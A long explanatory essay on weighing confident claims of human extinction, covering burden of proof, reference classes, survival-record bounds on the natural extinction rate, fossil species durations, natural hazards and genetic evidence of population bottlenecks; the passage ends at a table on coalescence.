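# How to weigh a confident claim of human extinction: mechanisms, base rates and reference classes

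## What a confident claim of extinction asserts, and what can support it

Human extinction is the death of every human being. Forecasters who need a question they can settle often also count a fall in world population below a stated number, such as 5,000 people, as extinction. Researchers have studied hazards that might cause extinction, including asteroid impacts, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence, and some have estimated its probability. Discussions of extinction often include two less severe outcomes, a global catastrophe, which kills a large stated share of humanity, often 10%, and a collapse, which destroys a state or a complex society whose people may survive.

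Estimates of the probability of human extinction vary widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists on these hazards and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, tried to persuade each other. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), published by the institute, reported that the median specialist put extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster at 1%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion had not materially changed either group's forecasts.

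Both groups' views are far from those of people who think that one particular thing will certainly, or almost certainly, kill everyone. These people often don't explain how it would happen. There are no past human extinctions to check their claim against, so a forecaster has to work out what else could justify such a high probability.

### Possible, too likely to ignore, nearly certain

People run three claims together when they talk about extinction.

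One confident claim is that extinction is possible. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) state this without qualification in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* and add that it could happen even this century. To support the claim, it is enough to identify one route to extinction that nobody can rule out, such as the impact of a big enough asteroid. The probability can be tiny. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century?*, an article by a data scientist, cites two estimates of the asteroid risk, 1 in 300 million and 1 in 1 million, and either would count as "possible".

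Another claim is that the probability of extinction is too high to ignore. In 2023 a group of AI researchers signed a 22-word statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They gave no probability, but even a small one would support the claim. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths. The argument then depends on whether the probability is 1% rather than one in a million, and on how much it would cost to reduce it.

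A claim that extinction is nearly certain by some date needs more support than a plausible route to extinction. The claimant also has to rule out all the ways people could survive: the hazard never arrives, governments stop it early, or it kills billions and then runs out. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that some people live cut off from the outside world for months at a time or have several years of food stored, and that a few survivors might be able to rebuild. For extinction to follow, those people must also die, or at least never recover. Advocates of near-certainty often offer evidence only that extinction is possible, typically a frightening scenario that may itself be sound.

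### Who has to prove what

A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and 90% is odds of 9 to 1. A forecaster who starts at 1% therefore needs evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by almost 900 to reach 90%.

In a discussion that the user AGB started on the Effective Altruism Forum about whether humanity could last a billion years, one commenter sensibly proposed that the burden of proof gets heavier as a probability approaches 1. On this rule, once people are arguing about leaving the other side a 10% or 1% chance, the burden falls on the confident person.

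The rule applies to optimists too. Somebody who gives extinction this century a 1% chance is 99% confident of survival, and needs a reason. One decent reason is that humans have already lasted a very long time (the survival bound turns this into a rate). But 1% is also ten thousand times one in a million, and a forecaster's track record won't show which figure is right, so both sides need an argument. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never goes below 1%. Under the usual logarithmic scoring rule, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better.

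Someone who claims a 10% chance of extinction has to point to something that earlier generations did not face, because humanity's long record of survival doesn't fit a risk that high every century. A critic who calls the risk negligible also has to give some reasons. If the claim is 90%, a critic who answers "no idea, perhaps 20%" is asserting very little, so nearly all the burden of proof falls on the claimant.

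Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, open with a different rule, from the astronomer Carl Sagan: apocalyptic predictions need better evidence than others because the stakes are greater. That seems wrong, or at least incomplete. High stakes increase the harm of believing a false alarm and of dismissing a true one, but they have no bearing on whether the alarm is true. Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower version, about policy, is that anyone who wants governments to restrict people's freedom on the strength of a high estimate must justify the estimate. A reader reasonably replied under their essay that someone who distrusts every estimate can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either. Requiring justification before coercion is a political principle, and it doesn't settle what a forecaster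 should believe.

Extreme probabilities can still be legitimate. AGB observed that surviving a billion years means surviving a million separate millennia, so either some of the individual probabilities are extremely close to 1 or their product is extremely close to 0. Everyone therefore has to be extremely confident about something, but that confidence is only justified if the model behind it is right. A fair coin has roughly a one-in-a-billion chance of landing heads thirty times in a row, though, as another commenter noted, anyone betting on a stranger's coin should worry mostly about whether it is fair. A further commenter guessed that decent forecasters who become utterly confident about a new question are wrong between 0.1% and 5% of the time, and recalled a figure of about 15% for political experts. These numbers are rough, and one comes from personal experience, but they suggest that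 a person's certainty alone can't justify 99% confidence in a listener.

### Turning the claim into a forecast

Suppose a columnist writes, "If they go ahead with ocean seeding, that's the end of us." Ocean seeding means spreading iron on the sea to grow plankton, which absorb carbon dioxide. The columnist could defend the prediction whatever happened, even though it sounds definite. A forecaster has to pin down four things about it, ideally by asking the columnist.

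- The outcome. "The end of us" could mean extinction, a global catastrophe or the collapse of a few states. Say the columnist means fewer than 5,000 people alive.
- The time window. Without a date the claim can never fail. Say the end of 2100.
- The conditions. "Go ahead" might cover a single trial. Say that ships spread at least a million tonnes of iron a year for ten years, starting before 2040.
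- The credence, meaning the columnist's degree of belief expressed as a probability. "That's the end of us" sounds like 95% or more.

The forecast is then that, if ships spread that much iron, there is a 95% probability that fewer than 5,000 people will be alive at the end of 2100. If the programme has a one-in-five chance of happening, this forecast adds only 19 percentage points to the overall probability of extinction. Since the columnist blames the iron, the forecaster should also ask for the probability without it, because someone who expects extinction by 2100 either way isn't making a claim about ocean seeding.

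The choice of outcome and time period can account for most of a disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes sceptics and worried forecasters whose estimates of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 differed by about 20 percentage points. On a broader question, which covered major falls in population and very low wellbeing as well as extinction over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%.

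A figure of 95% is also hard to interpret for an event that can happen only once. When a weather forecaster gives a 1 in 6 chance of rain, anyone can look back over many such days and check whether it rained on a sixth of them, but extinction allows no such check. The data scientist's article suggests reading such numbers only as a ranking of which hazards a person finds more likely than others. That reading discards too much, because credences of 60% and 95% could both put ocean seeding at the top of the list and would still call for quite different behaviour.

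### Past cases and causal detail

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report to the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, distinguished singular information, which is about the case a forecaster is considering, from distributional information, which is about how similar cases turned out. In a forecast of a new novel's sales, the author, style and plot are singular information, and the sales figures of novels in general are distributional. The set of similar cases is the reference class, and the frequency of the outcome within it is the base rate.

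Kahneman and Tversky thought that neglect of distributional information was perhaps the major error of intuitive prediction. They advised forecasters to choose a reference class, find out how its members fared, estimate the new case intuitively, and then adjust that estimate toward the class average. The less predictable such cases are, the larger the adjustment should be.

They called reasoning from the details of the case the "internal approach" and reasoning from similar cases the "external approach". The two approaches are now known as the inside view, a term Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) used in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, and the outside view. According to *Inside vs. outside view*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's reference pages, people now use both terms in several senses, and some would like to drop them. The original contrast between past cases and causal detail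 is clear enough to keep.

The inside view of extinction requires a mechanism, meaning a causal account of how a hazard would lead, step by step, to everyone's death. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues divide this account into three steps. The hazard must cause a catastrophe (probability c), the catastrophe must become global (probability g, given that it has happened), and the global catastrophe must kill the survivors (probability e, given the first two steps). The probability of extinction from that hazard is c × g × e. The columnist might begin with a plankton bloom that rots and strips oxygen from the sea, but must eventually explain how this would kill herders in Mongolia.

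The outside view is also hard to apply to extinction. Kahneman and Tversky conceded that some questions, such as when a cure for leukaemia will be found, are essentially unique and leave the expert with only information about the case itself (singular information). Narayanan and Kapoor put extinction from AI in that category, while granting that no reference class is ever clearly the correct one (the reference class problem). The human record also suffers from an observation selection effect. If a hazard had wiped humans out, nobody would be here to count it, so the record can make such hazards look rarer than they are. Beard and colleagues describe this as an "anthropic shadow".

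### The sum, and the puzzle about named paths

The total probability of extinction within a time window is a sum over hazards:

P(extinction) = P(H₁) × P(K₁ | H₁) + P(H₂) × P(K₂ | H₂) + … + P(Hₙ) × P(Kₙ | Hₙ) + U

Here H₁ to Hₙ are the known hazards, P(H₁) is the probability that the first occurs, and P(K₁ | H₁) is the probability that it kills everyone if it does. U is the probability of extinction from hazards that nobody has listed. Humans can go extinct only once, so the terms don't overlap, provided that a combination such as a war followed by a plague is counted as a separate term. Overlap makes little difference when the probabilities are small, but three hazards that would each, taken alone, have a 40% chance of killing everyone can't be added to give a 120% chance of extinction.

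In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe, a wider category than extinction, in the next century. He puts the risk from AI at 1 in 10, from climate change at 1 in 1,000 and from asteroids at 1 in 1 million, so AI accounts for more than half of the total. A total of 90% would require much larger risks from individual hazards. For example, ten independent hazards of equal probability would each need about a 21% chance of killing everyone.

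Asking for the mechanism behind a claim of extinction looks perverse, because the answer is a less probable story that sounds more convincing. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) calls extinction a "disjunctive event", because any of the known hazards could cause it, or something nobody foresaw. Any one path contributes part of the total probability, so it can't be more probable than extinction itself. Each added detail makes the path less probable still, though people tend to feel the opposite. In an experiment from the early 1980s that Yudkowsky describes, one group of professional analysts rated the probability of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. Another group rated the probability of the same break together with a Russian invasion of Poland, and gave significantly higher probabilities.

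Kahneman and Tversky's external approach seems to support the same conclusion, since it doesn't try to specify how a plan will fail. A builder can be confident that a building will run late without knowing whether a strike, the weather or a missing delivery will cause the delay. If seven independent problems each have a 10% chance of occurring, there is a 52% chance that at least one will.

But the builder has seen many late buildings. This suggests an answer to the puzzle, which still needs testing, that confidence in the sum must have a basis. That basis can be frequencies, as it is for the builder. It can be causal knowledge, as when an engineer calculates that a bridge won't bear its load, without any record of fallen bridges. Or it can be a general argument that names no cause, such as the doomsday argument, which reasons from where people now alive fall in the whole of human history.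 Narayanan and Kapoor add subjective judgment to induction and deduction, but they think it only excuses forecasters from explaining which of the other two they relied on.

If this answer is right, a mechanism can support the columnist's claim even if nobody expects events to follow that exact route. A route that stays plausible all the way to the herders is evidence that P(K | H) for ocean seeding isn't close to zero, and it makes similar routes more believable too. If nobody can find such a route after a serious search, the columnist needs another reason to think that probability is large.

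How much should hang on the missing mechanism? There is a strong, a moderate and a weak answer.

The strong version is that a forecaster should reject any claim of extinction that comes without a mechanism. In Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"* (2023), a professor of AI comes close to this, writing that extinction "calls for very specific explanations" and that those who claim it must provide them. The professor was responding to the 22-word statement, whose signatories had asked for the risk to be treated as a priority and had not predicted near-certain doom. A forecaster who applies the strong version to such statements will reject modest estimates as well as extravagant ones. The strong version is also wrong if any general argument can justify high confidence without specifying a mechanism.

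On a moderate view, high confidence in extinction needs either a mechanism or a general argument that is equally well supported. Observed frequencies can't provide this support because there is no record of human extinctions. A claim of 5% needs less support. The requirement that a general argument be equally well supported is hard to meet. Beard and colleagues rate the doomsday argument and similar arguments very low for rigour, handling of uncertainty and usefulness, though they think such arguments can still help a forecaster choose a starting credence.

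On the weak version, a mechanism raises the forecaster's credence in extinction, and the lack of one lowers it by an amount that depends on how hard people have looked. A claimant could in principle reach 90% without a mechanism. Few people would dispute that a mechanism helps, but a forecaster assessing the columnist's 95% also needs to know how much it should raise their credence.

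## Estimating the natural rate from human survival and from other species

To judge how far an argument should move their credence in extinction, a forecaster needs a starting credence. For hazards that people have always faced, such as eruptions, impacts and disease, the estimate can start from how long humans have already lasted. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses that length of time to set a limit on the extinction rate μ, the probability per year that the species dies out. The limit is meant to cover all natural hazards together, including any that nobody has thought of, so it can't be found by adding up a list of known hazards.

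### From 200,000 years to a yearly rate

If the annual extinction probability μ is constant, humanity's chance of surviving t years is (1 − μ)ᵗ, which is almost exactly exp(−μt) for small μ. If μ were 1 in 1,000, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be exp(−200), or roughly 1 in 10⁸⁷. Humans have lasted that long, so the rate was almost certainly lower.

How much lower depends on how lucky a forecaster thinks humans could have been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use two thresholds. For modest confidence, they find the μ that would have given humans a 1 in 10 chance of surviving this long. Setting exp(−μt) = 0.1 gives μ = 2.303/t, or about 1 in 87,000 a year when t = 200,000 years. For near certainty, they lower the chance of survival to one in a million, which gives μ = 13.816/t, or about 1 in 14,000 a year. Over a century, the extinction risk at these rates is about 0.11% and 0.7%.

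The starting date matters, because doubling t halves the bound. Anatomically modern human fossils from Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old. Fossils from Morocco are about 315,000 years old, though they may have a more primitive braincase. The older date has some independent support. *Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins* (van Holstein and Foley, 2024) corrects for gaps in the fossil record and puts the origin of *Homo sapiens* at 320,000 to 330,000 years ago. One could also count from the split with the Neanderthals or from the emergence of the genus *Homo*.

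| Record counted from | Years | Bound at 1 in 10 | Per century | Bound at one in a million | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 a year | 0.115% | 1 in 14,000 a year | 0.69% |
| Moroccan fossils | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 a year | 0.073% | 1 in 23,000 a year | 0.44% |
| Split with the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 a year | 0.039% | 1 in 43,000 a year | 0.23% |
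| Emergence of *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 a year | 0.0115% | 1 in 145,000 a year | 0.069% |

The bottom row gives the tightest bound but is the least reliable. The genus has lasted 2 million years, but every species in it except ours has died out. Following only the line that leads to living people means choosing a line already known to have survived. The top two rows are safer for estimating the extinction rate of our own species.

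All of these figures are upper bounds, not estimates. A long survival is most probable if μ is zero and almost as probable if μ is 1 in 100 million, so nobody can use it to tell a small rate from a tiny one. The 1 in 10 is the probability of surviving this long if the rate equals the bound. Turning that into a probability that the true rate exceeds the bound requires a prior view about μ. Someone who starts by treating every value of μ as equally plausible ends up with a 10% credence that it is above 1 in 87,000. Someone who starts by spreading their credence evenly across orders of magnitude, from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10,000, ends up with about 0.6%.

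For an actual estimate, Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, uses a formula for things that have never yet failed, 1/(3n), where n is the number of years without a failure. With n = 200,000 it gives about 1 in 600,000 a year, or 0.017% a century. (Rules that go straight from past duration to a forecast of future duration, such as the astrophysicist Richard Gott's, need a further assumption about where the present falls in humanity's whole span.)

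Even the loosest bound in the table is strong evidence against a confident claim of extinction from an old hazard. Someone who is 95% sure that a volcano will kill everyone by 2100, on the grounds that volcanoes are always that dangerous, is assuming a rate of about 4% a year. At that rate, humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 years would be a decimal point followed by about 3,500 zeros. The claim could still be right if it rested on evidence particular to this century, as a claim about asteroids would if astronomers found a giant one on course for Earth, but without such evidence it is untenable.

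### Does the risk stay constant?

The calculation assumes the same μ in every year, but if μ changes over time, the bound still applies to its average over the whole period.

Fossils also give some reason to think that extinction rates are fairly constant. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen took groups of fossil organisms and plotted the share of their lineages still alive at each age, using a logarithmic scale. A constant risk produces a straight line on such a plot, as it does for radioactive atoms, and he mostly found straight lines. He concluded, as Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution* explains, that a genus's age does not protect it from extinction. His explanation, the Red Queen hypothesis, was that competitors keep adapting too, so no lineage gains a permanent advantage.

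Van Valen and most of those who followed him worked with genera and families. In *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion*, Žliobaitė (2024) tested the law on individual mammal species and found convincingly straight lines for the six largest orders, including rodents, carnivores and primates. Hominins (humans and their extinct relatives) were an exception, because their risk of extinction seemed to rise with the age of the species. The data are few, and the effect shrinks if the analyst recognises fewer hominin species, so it may come from researchers being too ready to name new ones.

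The law seems weaker among fossil marine genera, where older genera survive extinction events better than younger ones. *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera* (Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to fragile genera tending to die out before they grow old. In its model, each genus has a fixed toughness and luck that varies from event to event. At each event, the model removes the genera with the lowest combination of toughness and luck until the number lost matches the real record. The only adjustable parameter was the size of the luck factor, yet the model's survival probabilities correlated at 0.95 with the real ones. Letting genera grow tougher as they aged did not measurably improve the model.

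According to *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic*, the age of an insect lineage made no difference to its extinction risk in calm periods, but older lineages were more likely to die out during the mass extinction about 252 million years ago. Johnson (2025), in *Curve-fitting alone cannot validate neutral theory*, doubts that extinction is generally higher among young species.

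These exceptions have a limited effect on the survival bound. If some species are hardier than others, a long record suggests that ours is one of the hardier ones, and its future risk should be lower than the past average. If species instead become more vulnerable as they age, today's rate would be above the average. But even if the risk had climbed steadily from zero over 200,000 years, today's rate would be twice the average, and the bound would move from 1 in 87,000 to 1 in 43,000. The plausible causes of a much sharper rise are things that people have built recently.

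### Would any survivor see a long record?

Only a species that has lasted long enough to develop science can date its own fossils. If developing science takes 200,000 years, every species that dates its fossils will find that it has survived at least that long, however dangerous its world. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues devote much of their paper to this observation selection effect.

They add a second variable to the calculation. T is the time at which humanity dies out, and S is the time at which it becomes able to study its own past, which might depend on language, writing or science. People can study their past only in histories where S comes before T. The calculation should therefore give the probability of a 200,000-year survival record among those histories alone, which depends on how S is distributed.

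In the simplest model, S arrives by chance with a constant probability θ per year, as it might if language had depended on one lucky mutation. The probability of a record of at least t years is then

((θ + μ)/θ) × exp(−μt) − (μ/θ) × exp(−(μ + θ)t)

If θ is large, observers appear almost at once and the expression reduces to the original formula, exp(−μt). As θ approaches zero, observers become extremely unlikely in any given year and the expression approaches (1 + μt) × exp(−μt). With t = 200,000, this limit raises the 1 in 10 bound from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 51,000, and the one-in-a-million bound from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000. These are the largest changes the selection effect can make to the two bounds in this model, and both are less than a factor of two.

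Suppose μ is 1 in 1,000 and θ is 1 in a million, so that a species typically lasts a thousand years but would typically need a million to produce observers. Nearly all such species die out first. The few that succeed do so after about 1,000 years on average, because those that would have taken longer have usually died out by then. Observers in such a species would therefore expect to find that it had a short history. Humans have found a long one, which is evidence against a high μ even after allowing for the fact that observers had to exist to find it.

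Snyder-Beattie and colleagues get similar results if θ grows over time, perhaps with population, or if observers require a short sequence of chance steps. With two steps and the same rates, the typical record is still only about 2,000 years. Having many steps changes the result, because the sum of many random waits is much more predictable than a single wait. With 16 very slow steps, an observer should expect a record of about 190,000 years even if μ is 1 in 14,000. But in that model, the chance of observers appearing within the first 10,000 years is below one in a trillion, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider unrealistic.

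In the extreme case, S takes a fixed time τ. The probability becomes exp(−μ(t − τ)), so only the years after τ are evidence about μ. If τ is 190,000 years, that leaves 10,000 years of evidence, and the 1 in 10 bound loosens to about 1 in 4,300 a year, or 2.3% a century. If τ is the full 200,000 years, survival provides no evidence about μ.

If μ is 1 in 10,000 per year and a species always takes 200,000 years to reach science, its chance of surviving that long is exp(−20), or about 1 in 485 million (the paper gives 1 in 200 million). A defender of this model can say that the improbability is no objection, since nobody would be left to ask the question in the other histories. But observers could also arise at this extinction rate by developing quickly. A species that reached science in 10,000 years would have a 37% chance of surviving that long. Unless the chance of developing so fast is below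 about 1 in 180 million, most observers at this extinction rate would have short histories. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say it would be exceptionally overconfident to set the odds that low.

That seems right, though their direct evidence is thin. They note that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago, so the timing evidently varied a lot. But engraved ochre is very different from science, which came only after settled civilisation. Baum notes that settled civilisation may have needed the mild climate of the past 10,000 years. If humans had to wait for the right climate, S was less random than the simple model assumes.

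Even so, an earlier warm period lasted from about 130,000 to 115,000 years ago. Humans who developed science then would have needed to survive for only some 80,000 years. At μ = 1 in 10,000, surviving that long is about 160,000 times more probable than surviving for 200,000 years. So the selection effect could mask a rate that high only if the chance of reaching science in the earlier warm period was below about 1 in 160,000. It might have been that low, but we would need a good argument to be sure.

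### How long other species last

Other species offer a check on the bound, because human scientists would exist whether a given extinct antelope species had lasted one million years or five. Biologists usually measure extinction rates in extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY). One E/MSY is a μ of one in a million per year, or 0.01% per century.

For mammals, the estimates that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collect range from 0.023 to 1.8 E/MSY, a factor of almost 80. The highest, from *Has the Earth's sixth mass extinction already arrived?* (Barnosky, Matzke and colleagues), is based on fossils, and the lowest, from *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction* (De Vos, Joppa and colleagues, 2015), is based on the DNA of living species. Another fossil estimate, for mammals of the past 66 million years, is 0.4, and DNA-based estimates for primates run from about 0.22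 to 0.36. The full range corresponds to an extinction risk of 0.0002% to 0.018% per century.

*Closing the gap between palaeontological and neontological speciation and extinction rate estimates* (Silvestro, Warnock and colleagues, 2018) traces disagreements between rates estimated from fossils and from living species to differences in concepts as well as methods. Fossils are direct evidence that a lineage disappeared, but De Vos and colleagues point out that fossils give coarse dates, come mostly from hard-bodied sea creatures, and usually identify a genus rather than a species. A genus dies out only when its last species does, so genus-level extinction rates necessarily underestimate species-level rates, as *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* notes.

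DNA-based methods start from the family tree of living species and infer from its branching pattern how many other branches died out. They cover many more kinds of organism than fossils do, but researchers still argue about whether a tree of survivors contains enough information to distinguish extinctions from slow formation of new species. Fossil and DNA methods can also differ on what counts as an extinction. If a species gradually changes until palaeontologists give it a new name, a list of fossils would show the old species disappearing, while a family tree would show an unbroken branch because no population died out.

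The disagreement hardly matters to a forecaster, because all these rates are far below the 200,000-year bounds. However, the fossil figure of 1.8 E/MSY is higher than the 1 in 870,000 a year from the 2-million-year record of *Homo*, which is another reason not to rely on that row of the table.

Extinct hominins are closer relatives but a much smaller sample. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite a median hominin species range of 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correction for sampling bias. But in their source, *Temporal ranges and ancestry in the hominin fossil record* by Robinson, Campbell and colleagues (2018), these figures are averages, and the increase comes from allowing for errors in dating. The choice of species matters as much as the dating. The average over all named hominins is 430,000 years. It rises to 500,000 without *Homo sapiens* and the species known from a single site, and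 to 620,000 if doubtful species are merged with their neighbours.

Fossils nearly always understate how long a species lasted, because the oldest and youngest finds are unlikely to be its first and last members. Van Holstein and Foley correct for missing fossils and estimate that the 16 extinct hominin species in their data lasted an average of 1.0 to 1.3 million years, depending on the model. If hominin species last about a million years, their extinction rate is about one in a million per year, or 0.01% per century, which is higher than most estimates for mammals. But some of these hominins may have died out because *Homo sapiens* outcompeted them, and *Homo sapiens* now faces no such threat from another human species.

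So a natural extinction rate of roughly 1 in 10,000 per century is a reasonable starting point. The true rate could easily be ten times lower, but it is unlikely to be ten times higher, as that would put it close to the 1 in 10 bound from the Ethiopian fossils.

### What is unusual about humans

A forecaster can try to improve on the mammal average by looking at human traits. According to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, a large habitat range, a large population and a varied diet lower the risk of extinction, while slow breeding and a large body are sometimes associated with a higher risk.

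Geographic range has the best support. Žliobaitė notes that species with larger ranges are less likely to go extinct. This makes sense because a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone across all the environments in which people live (*Extinction of the human species*). Diet has some support too. *Dietary specialization is linked to reduced species durations* (Balisi, Casey and Van Valkenburgh, 2018) examined 40 million years of North American fossil dogs and found that species with specialised diets tended not to last as long.

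The evidence on whether abundance protects a species from extinction is mixed. *Abundance does not predict extinction risk in the fossil record* reports that result for marine plankton, although ecologists generally expect rare species to be in more danger. The evidence on body size is also mixed. Žliobaitė found effectively no relationship between body mass and how long fossil mammal species lasted, and many of the large mammals that died out more recently did so after humans arrived.

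On balance, these traits should lower the estimate, but nobody knows by how much. Most of them are recent. For most of the past 200,000 years, humans were few and lived in a small part of the world, and they still survived. The survival bound doesn't account for the eight billion people alive now, so it is conservative for hazards that kill people in one place.

### Counting the hazards themselves

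If a natural event that reliably kills everyone happened at a rate above the bound, the bound would be wrong. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore compare the bound with published estimates of how often the worst natural events occur.

| Event | Average interval | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Eruption of at least 1,000 km³ (recent estimate) | 17,000 years | 0.59% |
| Eruption of at least 1,000 km³ (older estimate) | 1.1 million years | 0.009% |
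| Asteroid at least 1 km across | 500,000 years | 0.02% |
| Asteroid at least 5 km across | 6 million years | 0.0017% |
| Flood basalt (lava covering a vast region) | 32 million years | 0.0003% |
| Nearby supernova | 100 million years | 0.0001% |
| Gamma-ray burst | 170 million years | 0.00006% |
| Vacuum collapse (a hypothetical change in the state of empty space) | over 1 billion years | under 0.00001% |

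These are probabilities that the event happens, and the probability that it kills everyone is lower. Only the large eruptions come near the bounds. The paper describes a recent estimate of their rate, 1 in 17,000 a year, as exceeding the one-in-a-million bound, but it is slightly below that bound of 1 in 14,000. The estimate is about five times the 1 in 87,000 bound, so large eruptions can't usually cause human extinction.

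If eruptions of this size happen once every 17,000 years, humans have lived through about 12 in 200,000 years. If each had a 20% chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving all 12 would be less than 1 in 10. So P(K | H) is probably below 20% for eruptions of this size. Baum lists four from the past 100,000 years, in New Zealand, Japan, Guatemala and Indonesia. The Indonesian eruption, Toba, was by far the largest, and researchers still dispute how it affected the human population.

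The same method doesn't work for asteroids, because humans should have experienced a 1 km impact less than once in 200,000 years. Their survival is therefore almost no evidence of what such an impact would do, and a forecaster has to use physics instead. Some researchers estimate that a 1 km impact is below the threshold for a global catastrophe, and that impacts large enough to interfere seriously with photosynthesis happen about once in 15 million years.

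Palaeontologists define a mass extinction as the loss of more than three-quarters of species in a geologically short time, according to Barnosky and colleagues. There have been five in roughly the past 540 million years. Adding 13 lesser episodes makes 18, or about one every 30 million years. Even if every one had been certain to kill a species like ours, they would add only about 0.0003% a century to the natural extinction risk.

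### Where the long record stops helping

The main limit on this result, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge, is that it covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. It excludes nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced AI. It also excludes the columnist's ocean seeding, because humans were not adding iron to the sea 100,000 years ago.

For new hazards, the same method gives only a very loose upper bound. Baum counts 77 years from the first nuclear weapon to 2022. A record of that length gives a 1 in 10 bound of about 3% a year, and a constant risk of 3% a year would mean a 95% chance of extinction within a century. The method therefore can't rule out a claim that a recent technology is nearly certain to cause extinction. It doesn't support the claim either, because a loose upper bound is no evidence that the rate is high.

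Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect the new risks are larger than the old ones. They cite President Kennedy's view that the chance of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis was between one in three and one in two. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused human extinction, a one-in-three chance of war would imply an extinction risk of about 1 in 3,000 for that year, more than four times their most cautious bound. The one-in-a-thousand figure is only an illustration, and a forecaster would want to know how a nuclear war could cause extinction before using it.

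Baum objects that old hazards such as asteroids and solar storms may arrive as often as ever but now hit a different kind of society. In 1859 a solar storm disrupted telegraph systems. Storms of that size come perhaps once in 100 to 500 years, and for nearly all of human history they did no harm because there were no power grids to damage. Baum also documents seven occasions between 1990 and 2018 when a small asteroid exploding in the atmosphere prompted some kind of military reaction, and suggests that a similar explosion, which early humans would have experienced only as a bright light and a bang, could now set off a nuclear war by mistake.

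Disease may be the best example. A pathogen that appeared 100,000 years ago might have killed one isolated band of people and died out with them, leaving nothing for archaeologists to find. The same pathogen today could spread by plane. Baum argues that deep history is therefore compatible even with a high probability of extinction from natural pandemics today. There is also more contact between people and wild animals than there used to be, although people now have medicine.

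Baum is right that the survival of foragers for 200,000 years is poor evidence about the resilience of modern systems such as container shipping. But much of the argument concerns the collapse of civilisation, which Baum considers comparably serious and thinks more likely than extinction in nearly all of these scenarios. Losing a power grid would be a disaster for the people who depend on it, but some people don't depend on one. To explain how fragile societies could lead to extinction, Baum imagines a future in which nobody farms for subsistence any more and a catastrophe leaves subsistence farming as the only way to survive. Humans in that future would be more vulnerable than their ancestors were, but the scenario doesn't describe the present world.

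The two papers also disagree less than they appear to. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that modern travel could spread a disease further and that a government could mistake an impact for an attack. For such mixed cases, they suggest asking how much modern conditions would have to multiply the natural risk. If someone puts the chance of extinction from a natural disease at 1 in 1,000 a year, and the survival record caps the purely natural part at somewhere between 1 in 14,000 and 1 in 870,000, then modern life must have made extinction from disease at least 14 times more likely, and perhaps more than 870 times. Air travel and crowded cities might conceivably do that, but the person making the claim has to show how, after accounting for vaccines, quarantine and several billion extra people, which all reduce the risk.

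## Reading population bottlenecks and near misses

A species can survive for 200,000 years and still have come close to extinction several times. The columnist might argue that humans nearly died out once without ocean seeding, so they must be easy to wipe out. The usual evidence for such a near miss is a population bottleneck, a sharp fall in a population's size before it recovers. The two best-known candidates for humans, both disputed by researchers, are a fall about 930,000 years ago, which some geneticists infer from the DNA of living people, and one attributed to the eruption of Toba, in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago.

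### What DNA can show about past numbers

Everyone inherits one copy of each chromosome from each parent. The two copies of any stretch of DNA descend from a single ancestor, where their lines of descent "coalesce". Mutations have built up on both lines since then, so the number of differences between the copies shows roughly how long ago that ancestor lived. Lines coalesce within fewer generations in a small population than in a large one, so a period in which unusually many coalesce looks like a period when the population was small.

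Geneticists estimate the effective population size, Nₑ, this way. It is the size of an idealised population, with random mating and constant numbers, in which lines would coalesce at the observed rate. Peede, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Not Just Ne Ne-More*, note that Nₑ generally differs from the number of individuals alive. In the idealised population, two lines have a 1 in 2Nₑ chance of coalescing in each generation, so the share of pairs that coalesce within g generations is about 1 − exp(−g/2Nₑ).

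| Episode | Nₑ | Generations | Pairs of lines that meet during it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117,000 years at a larger size | 10,000 | 4,875 | 22% |
| 117,000 years at the size proposed for human ancestors | 1,280 | 4,875 | 85% |
| 500 years at that same size | 1,280 | 21 | 0.8% |
| Northern elephant seals in the 19th century | 6 | 6 | 41% |

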